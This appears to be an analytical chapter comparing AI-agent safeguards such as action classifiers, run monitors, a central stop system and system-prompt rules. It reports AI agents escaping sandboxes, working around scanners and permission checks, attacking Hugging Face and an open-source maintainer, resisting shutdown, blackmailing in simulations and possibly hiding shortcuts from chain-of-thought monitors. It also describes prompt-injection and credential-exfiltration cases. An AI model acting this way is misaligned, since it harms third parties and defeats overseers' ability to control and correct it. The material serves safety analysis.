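The second stage cuts the number of false alarms per 10,000 ordinary actions from 850 to 40, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through, to about 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because people who are constantly interrupted tend to turn the checks off. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, since the agent is told why its action was blocked and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

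In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It could make the same mistake if the shop's clerk asked the agent to "clear out the old accounts" and the agent tried to permanently delete the account of every customer who hadn't ordered this year. The clerk asked for some accounts to be removed, but may not have meant all of those, or meant them to be gone for good.

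### What a 17% miss rate means

If an agent attempts ten overeager actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52. A true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30% is consistent with that result, which puts the chance of at least one miss in ten actions between 61% and 97%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to catch.

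The misses are probably also correlated. If the classifier mistakes a vague instruction for consent, it may approve every action that follows from that instruction. Misses would then cluster in fewer sessions, but those sessions could go badly wrong.

The classifier can judge only the actions that reach it. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, more rarely, started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

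### Auto mode compared with people and other defences

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often they approve harmful ones. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

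The testers weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

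Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the company only fixed the examples it was shown.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show almost nothing about what the classifier adds. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

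*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode without requiring an attack to fool the agent first. The researchers proposed tool calls that AgentDojo's ordinary tasks didn't need, including those an attacker would want. They counted an attack as left open if the defence would have allowed every call the attack required. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the rules.

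| Defence | How it decides | Attacks left open | Legitimate optional calls refused | Task completion lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Classifier | 74 of 581 | 1.3–2.5% | 3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | Classifier | 25 of 609 | 5.4% | 11.3 points |
| Progent | Code enforces rules a model writes | 34 of 609 | 13.3% | 0 points |
| CaMeL | Code tracks where data came from | 16 of 609 | 32.3% | 21.6 points |
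| AC4A | Code enforces rules a model writes | 46 of 609 | 29.4% | 35.1 points |

Auto mode left the largest share of attacks open, about 13%, and refused the fewest legitimate calls. Permission Assistant is also a classifier but left only 4% open, so auto mode's leniency comes at least partly from what Anthropic designed it to block, which is actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Many unneeded calls in an office task are none of these. Progent shows that a stricter defence doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks, although the agents that did the tasks didn't all use the same model. The test also gave auto mode each call without the earlier steps it would normally receive.

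Most Claude Code users now depend on this classifier unless they change the setting. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### When every step looks harmless

A task with many steps can favour the defender. Sharma, Tong and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps, with the attacker having a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the project had ten independent steps, the attacker would get detailed answers to all of them only about 0.6% of the time. An attacker who needs many successes therefore faces much worse odds than an overeager agent, which can do damage if the classifier misses a single action.

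This advantage disappears if each request looks innocent on its own. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of honest requests would let ten out of ten honest-looking requests through about 99.5% of the time. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers in biology know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Lowering the threshold for blocking helps little, because it would block real researchers too.

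Agents' actions raise the same problem. The shop's agent has to open customer records and send emails, and either action alone would pass a check, but together they can send the records to the wrong person. Auto mode's classifier receives the session's earlier tool calls, so it might connect the two actions, but it doesn't receive what those calls returned. A monitor that reviews whole runs can look for patterns that no single action reveals. An attacker can also spread requests over several conversations, and OpenAI says its safeguards have become better at using context from more than one conversation.

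### When the user's request carries the attack

Auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, but that evidence is misleading if an attacker has tricked the user into pasting a hostile prompt. After a phishing exercise on its own staff, Anthropic concluded that there is "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch" when the user types the instruction.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues saw the same effect. They normally put the instruction to make each test call in the system prompt. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Users want much of this behavior, since a classifier that overruled them whenever they asked for something unusual would be useless. But it means auto mode's protection depends on whether a request appears to come from the user.

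An agent can create the same confusion when it hands work to another agent, because the second agent receives the instruction as though a user had written it. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier no longer considers whether the user seems to have consented, but it still has to recognise that an action would leak data. A network block would stop the transfer even if nothing recognised it as a leak, unless the destination was on the allowlist.

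## Monitors that watch and raise alarms

A blocking classifier has to decide before an action happens, so it can't take later steps into account. A monitor can, but some harm may already have happened by the time it raises an alarm, and how much more follows depends on the response to the alarm.

### Coverage, detection, escalation and stopping

A monitor limits harm only if four things happen in order. The table shows how each could fail if the shop had a monitor watching for lost customer records.

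| Part | What has to happen | How it could fail at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor receives a record of the activity. | The shop adds a second agent and nobody connects it to the monitor. |
| Detection | The monitor recognises the activity as a problem. | Two hundred deletions look like a routine tidying of duplicates. |
| Escalation | The alarm reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act. | The alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. |
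| Stopping | The run ends. | The owner closes the chat window, but the agent keeps working on the server. |

If each of the four parts works 90% of the time when the ones before it have worked, the monitor stops only 66% of incidents (0.9^4). Delays also add up, so an alarm that sounds within a minute does little good if nobody acts on it for three hours. A detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a monitor prevents.

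### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitor reviews one action at a time. This is quick and takes little compute, but a model can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI saw this on another task given to the long-running model that escaped its sandbox to publish a speedrun result. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login token, and the model then deliberately worked around the scanner.

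After several incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run. It looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set, and it can pause the session and alert the user. A false alarm causes little disruption because the user can tell the model to carry on. But this makes the safeguard depend on the user's attention, which tends to fade when interruptions are frequent. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

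OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't publish a catch rate, and the model doesn't always misbehave the same way when a session is replayed.

Some of the severity ratings seem too low. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model had no good reason to connect to other live machines under its user's name and try to get into colleagues' machines, but it did both. Neither case did much harm, but a monitor that misses such attempts could also miss one that succeeds.

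A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This can reveal an intention that its actions don't. The model that worked around the scanner stated in its reasoning that it was trying to do so. During the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A monitor that saw only the agent's commands would have seen a gap of a few minutes. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

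### The gap in July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning. These covered many of its reinforcement-learning runs on frontier models and a large majority of its internal coding-agent use, but not the security tests in which the attack began.

The gap followed from a judgement about risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on frontier training runs and internal deployments because those combined advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But the security tests also gave advanced models tools, and ran them without the production classifiers. The test runs with the fewest other safeguards also lacked a reasoning monitor.

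Coverage can vary widely within one company. OpenAI published its account of the monitor for whole runs on 20 July, the same day its staff connected their own security alert to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the incident is a poor test of how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. It is also unclear from OpenAI's estimate whether the alert would have come before or after the agents got onto the internet on 8 July.

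More coverage would have helped only if someone had acted on the alerts, and OpenAI had already failed to act on several warnings. The earliest came on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, the package service that later became the agents' main way out. Other agents succeeded within 18 days. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

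According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network on 27 June. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. Coverage and detection had both worked, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board by the time Artifactory crashed a week later, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. The company accidentally wiped the board while repairing the service, then resumed the tests. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

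This weakens the claim that a reasoning monitor would have prevented the breach, since OpenAI had received an alert about the same test in June and let the test continue. But an agent's written statement that it is attacking another company is much harder to dismiss during a hacking test than a network scan is. A reasoning monitor might have given the responders the information they needed to make a better decision.

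Hugging Face announced its security incident on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its part in it. OpenAI was also slow to stop the test, taking more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin shutting it down.

Some warnings also have to reach people outside the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records.

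### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it determined that its Astra models might have critical hacking ability, and it extended the requirement to everything those models do with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. This gives a company a strong incentive to monitor only what it considers risky, which is how the security tests went unmonitored.

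To keep the cost down, the system reviews activity in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in order:

1. Probes check the model's internal activity. They run on every token the model produces.
2. A model reviews what the probes flag.
3. An investigative agent looks further into the suspicious cases.
4. An automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

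The later layers examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They can correct a probe's false alarm but not a miss, because they only receive the cases that the probes flag. The probes therefore have to err towards raising too many alarms.

OpenAI evaluates the monitor on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat the monitor. Recorded incidents are useful for checking that an old failure won't recur, but the audits and red-team exercises matter more for estimating how often the monitor will miss a new one.

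The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these limits, an agent could keep going for an hour after the system first picks up the problem, which is about how long the model in the speedrun test needed to find a hole in its sandbox.

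The second time limit does improve escalation, because a suspicious test is now paused when staff are unsure whether it is safe. In June, the on-call staff could let such a test continue without proving that it was safe. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut runs down automatically.

### The run that didn't stop

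On 20 September 2026, a research model in training got past its sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor covered the run and detected the problem quickly; news reports put the alert within about 15 minutes. According to OpenAI's incident report, as cited in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later.

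The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The run ended roughly two hours and 40 minutes after the model's first successful question.

Detection had improved greatly since July, when agents were online for 11 days before OpenAI received the alert that exposed them, but the ability to stop agents had improved much less. The direct cause of the delay was the failed automatic shutdown, but staff were also slow to step in. If the alert belonged to the most serious category, the August rule gave them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run, and they missed that deadline by about two hours.

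Automation can make this kind of delay more likely. Someone who acknowledges an alert and expects the system to stop the run has less reason to check that it did. One remedy would be to keep the alarm open until the system confirms that the model has stopped producing output.

The questions seem to have done little damage, since TechSpot reports that the model was trying to answer a research question. OpenAI still paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It also abandoned that training run, and it plans to start a new one with further alignment work. An agent with a more harmful aim would have had the same amount of time to act.

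### Control Room

By November OpenAI had installed a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as tracking every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halting a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A model needs computing power for each new piece of output, and Control Room works by refusing it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, describes the steps:

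1. A monitor finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request, so the model produces nothing more.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which lets the software reuse a recent permission instead of checking with Control Room every time. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this shortcut. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants stops to be immediate.

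Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests until it is working again. An agent therefore can't keep running by disabling it. But a fault in Control Room can also halt OpenAI's frontier research. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system, which already has its own way to take a model offline.

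The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September, an automatic order sent at the moment of the alert would have stopped the model within 13 minutes of its first successful question. If staff had used their full 30 minutes to decide, stopping it would have taken about 43 minutes. If nobody had given the order, Control Room would have made no difference. The permission check is deterministic, but the decision that triggers it comes from a probabilistic monitor or a person.

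Refusing to run the model doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent has already started, because ordinary software can keep running without the model. In July, some agents had programs on Hugging Face's servers that sent back results every few minutes. After stopping the agents, someone would still have had to find and remove those programs.

Control Room also works only where OpenAI controls the software that runs the model. If an agent copied a model's weights to a computer outside OpenAI, the software there could run the model without requesting Control Room's permission. Stan reports that experts have a similar concern about proposals for AI "kill switches", because large models run across many data centres, which a company may not fully control.

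### Why the reasoning has to be candid

Much of the case for monitoring depends on models writing down what they are really doing. Today's models often do, because working through a hard problem in writing helps them solve it. But the written reasoning is not guaranteed to be complete or accurate, and training can make it less so.

If the grader in a reinforcement-learning run lowers the score whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as looking up the answer to a test, the model can raise its score by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. A grader that detects shortcuts only by reading the reasoning rewards both equally.

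Either way, the model would mention shortcuts less often, and anyone who read only its reasoning would see that as a success. But if the model still took shortcuts and had only stopped mentioning them, a monitor that relied on its reasoning would miss more of them than before.

OpenAI has accidentally let a grader see models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's published evidence is consistent with the mistake doing little harm, but the review argues that it is also consistent with serious harm to monitoring.

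The review's example is a model that mentions a harmful goal in only 0.1% of its reasoning. If the grader marked down only those cases, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. By these figures, the grader would have had to mark down only about 15 runs in a million. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

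General tests of candour could easily miss such a change. OpenAI has released a set of tests that measure how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour, including from its reasoning alone. The score combines how often the monitor detects the target behaviour with how often it correctly clears cases without it. A model that had learned to hide one rare goal could still score as well as before, because its reasoning would be just as informative about everything else the tests covered.

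The same problem can arise when a developer responds to what its monitors find. After July, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. If those graders also read the model's reasoning, they could teach it to conceal the behaviour the monitors are supposed to catch. Grading only its actions doesn't directly reward it for hiding its intentions.

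OpenAI's probes provide some protection because they read the model's internal activity instead of its words. If a model takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it in its reasoning, its internal activity may still show signs of the shortcut. But the probes can miss things, and the more careful reviewers never see a run that the probes don't flag.

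## Instructions in the system prompt

The shop could also add the sentence "Never delete a customer record" at the top of the system prompt. This takes a minute and applies from the next run. It also covers ways of deleting data that nobody listed in advance, because the model can work out what the sentence means. But if the model calls a delete tool anyway, the sentence doesn't stop the harness from running the call.

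### Why a model follows written rules

The shop's rule reaches the model in the same prompt as the clerk's request and any email from a stranger. Markers show whether each part came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model processes the rule and the email the same way, as tokens that affect what it writes next. Nothing in its basic design stops the email from having more influence than the rule.

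Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text from a tool is to be treated as information, not as instructions to follow. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called this ranking an "instruction hierarchy" and trained a model to apply it. The model learned to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with the system prompt, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted with it. OpenAI has continued this work in a project called IH-Challenge, according to gentic.news' *The Instruction Hierarchy Crisis*.

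Other training can work against the ranking. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that had to publish a post on a practice social media site. Its instructions required the post to show a particular update date and hour, but the site had no way to set them. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Rewards like this teach a model to get past whatever blocks the task, which can include a written rule.

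### Forgotten and conflicting rules

A rule can become less effective as a run gets longer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained a model specifically to remember them, the model kept behaving as intended for longer.

Rules can also drop out of the prompt. When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, the harness replaces the earlier record with a summary (compaction). The system prompt normally stays in place. But if the clerk says halfway through a run to leave one customer's account alone, that rule stays in the prompt only if the summary includes it. The harness can keep such rules from being lost by storing the user's rules in a separate list and adding them to the prompt at every turn.

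A model can also remember a rule but follow a conflicting instruction. In the NanoGPT test, the model followed the contest's submission instructions instead of OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack. Under the trained ranking, OpenAI's instruction should have taken priority, because the contest page was only text the model had read. But the page described how to complete the task, and OpenAI's instruction limited how the model could complete it. Telling the model to ignore the contest's submission rules might have helped, but a developer can't foresee every such conflict.

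Messages from other agents cause similar problems. One agent resumed its attack on Hugging Face after another agent told it "GO", even though it had noted that its instructions covered only the test's own target. The other agent had no authority to change those instructions. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions when other agents try to persuade them otherwise or when they find exposed passwords.

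### Hostile text

Prompt injection deliberately exploits the same weakness. Its success rate per attempt ranges from under 0.1% to over 50%, depending on the model and the test. Even a trustworthy tool can return text that contains an injection. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project description containing hostile instructions.

Hostile text can also outlast the session in which it arrives. Many agents keep notes between sessions or read a file of standing instructions when they start. If injected text gets into either, the harness loads it again in every later session. The model may then treat it as the user's own instructions, which rank above text from a tool.

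An attacker can also get hostile text to the agent through the user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The colleague pasted it. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but it included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

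A rule to do only what the user wants, however firmly worded, would have made no difference, because Claude followed the user's message exactly. The employee presumably didn't want to leak the credentials, but the prompt didn't indicate that. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same.

A rule against sending credentials outside the company, like the hard denies in auto mode, might stop some of these attacks, but the model would have to refuse a direct request from its user. Anthropic concluded that the only dependable defence is an environment that blocks the outgoing connection and keeps the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

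When Anthropic's staff later shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Those agents could therefore find a working attack there. Anthropic added distinctive text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### How much a prompt can change

A good system prompt can still make a large difference. When Anthropic found weaknesses in child safety while testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it largely addressed them by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and left the training fixes for later models. A developer can make such a change in hours, but it protects only the product that uses the prompt, so another company building on the same model would have to write its own.

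OpenAI reports a much larger effect. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test to measure how often models taking ExploitGym try to compromise infrastructure outside their task. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, neither of which the July agents had. OpenAI's prompts for its coding agent, Codex, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, while its prompts for evaluating research models are shorter and more general.

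The 100-fold figure doesn't show how much the prompt contributed, because OpenAI changed the harness too. A harness can affect which tools a model has and how long it works, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the July message board when they reasoned more. Testing each prompt with each harness would separate the two effects.

The result is also preliminary. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case rather than the average. It gives the size of the reduction but not the starting rate. It attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness and prompt in one passage and to Codex's in another.

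Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands in July. If the rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure fell from 20% of runs to 0.2%, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 independent runs would still be about 86%.

### Explicit prohibitions

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. According to the risk consultancy Digitalis, this happened during a "code and action freeze", an explicit instruction to make no further changes without permission. Software companies often back a freeze with a technical lock that rejects changes, but this one was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the database. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating development databases from live ones, which would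 protect live data whether or not an agent obeyed.

The deletion shows that an agent can break a clear rule, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Experiments that year showed that prohibitions help but are not reliable. In simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, models managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair. Instructions that explicitly prohibited such conduct made blackmail less common but did not come close to eliminating it.

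Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown even when instructed to allow it. The wording of the instruction affected how often they did so. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although the system prompt is supposed to have priority.

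### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Tests in 2026 found the same problem in much more capable models. In July, AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards. In each run, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

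In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target uses. It submitted malicious code to a public project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted hostile instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's researchers cautioned that these came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate cases.

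During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had honestly misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped the attack. AISI tested this by replaying the run with different information.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the replay. It had four steps:

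1. The researchers stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and compacted everything up to that point into a summary.
2. They added statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Some versions had one such edit and others had as many as 16.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program invented the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.
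4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit prohibition reduced attacks far more than the facts that should have made it unnecessary, so a developer who wants an agent to leave something alone should say so directly. But 12% is a high failure rate for an attack on a stranger, and with only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

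This test put the limits in an edited summary, not in the system prompt. Developers usually put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, and a model might give them more weight there. The edits also contradicted other parts of the summary, and in at least one run Mythos 5 reasoned about the contradictions before it attacked.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

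Forgetting doesn't explain the replay, because the information was in the summary Mythos 5 had just received, and the model usually answered correctly when asked. But a model that can answer a question when asked can still fail to consider it while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers who use an assistant keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other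 model in the comparison. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support this.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and think the likely motive is finishing the task. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the researchers had no access to details of the model's training, so their evidence about the cause is indirect. Anthropic found similar bias when it investigated its own security-test incidents, including one in which it had wrongly told Claude there was no internet access. Claude tended to disregard or misread signs that it was on the real internet.

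A rule is especially vulnerable to this kind of reasoning when the model has to judge the facts to apply it. If the shop's rule is never to delete a genuine customer's record, the model can classify a record as test data and delete it on the grounds that the rule doesn't apply. "Never delete a record" leaves less to interpret, but it also forbids deletions that the shop wants.

Motivated reasoning can also undermine a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in Anthropic's incident with Mythos 5, the company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's false reasoning made it look acceptable.

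A separate check that evaluates the action directly, as an action classifier does, might work better. When the summary contained enough information, Mythos 5 usually answered a direct question about the action correctly, even though it would have attacked if left to continue. With fewer than about four edits, it usually answered the question incorrectly too.

### Other models

Six of the seven models in the replay, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would cause real harm. The result partly depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

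AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named the target the model was supposed to attack and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
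|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because the attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's priorities might well go ahead with the attack, and the two later OpenAI models in the table did attack more often. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because it often reached its text limit before it had finished.

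Some of the fall in attacks from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models may be real progress. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so AISI can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The attacks were still outside its assigned task, even in a simulation.

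AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra took such actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its own evaluations. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI is describing many kinds of restriction together, while AISI tested one kind of violation with the model's cybersecurity classifiers turned off. A model can improve on average and still get worse at following one rule, so a shop that relies on a rule against deleting records would need to test that rule again with each new model.

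## Does the ranking hold?

A database that rejects delete commands will reject them from next year's model too. The usual case for ranking deterministic safeguards above probabilistic ones generalises from examples like this:

1. A deterministic safeguard gives the same answer whatever the model outputs, so it doesn't depend on the model's choices.
2. Getting past it therefore takes a flaw in the software or the rules, and persuading the model achieves nothing.
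3. Such flaws are rarer than successful persuasion, and a flaw that someone repairs stays repaired.
4. Deterministic safeguards are therefore stronger.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports a ranking of two groups, not six tiers. Sandboxes and permission scoping rank above classifiers and system prompts, but there is no reason in the argument to rank a sandbox above a permission check or a classifier above a prompt. Monitors and knowledge removal don't fit neatly into either group.

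Security engineers expect a fix to work every time. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, writes that nobody would call a database vulnerability fixed if the fix worked 99.99% of the time. He contrasts this with a benchmark on which prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2% of cases within 15 attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 515 attempts. By comparison, chip makers and encryption developers changed their products in response to an attack on the AES encryption standard that needed hundreds of millions of measurements.

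But that standard applies to known flaws. Alderson accepts that people and agents will always find ways around a system as a whole, so the argument is incomplete without evidence that undiscovered flaws are rare.

### Checks that rely on the agent

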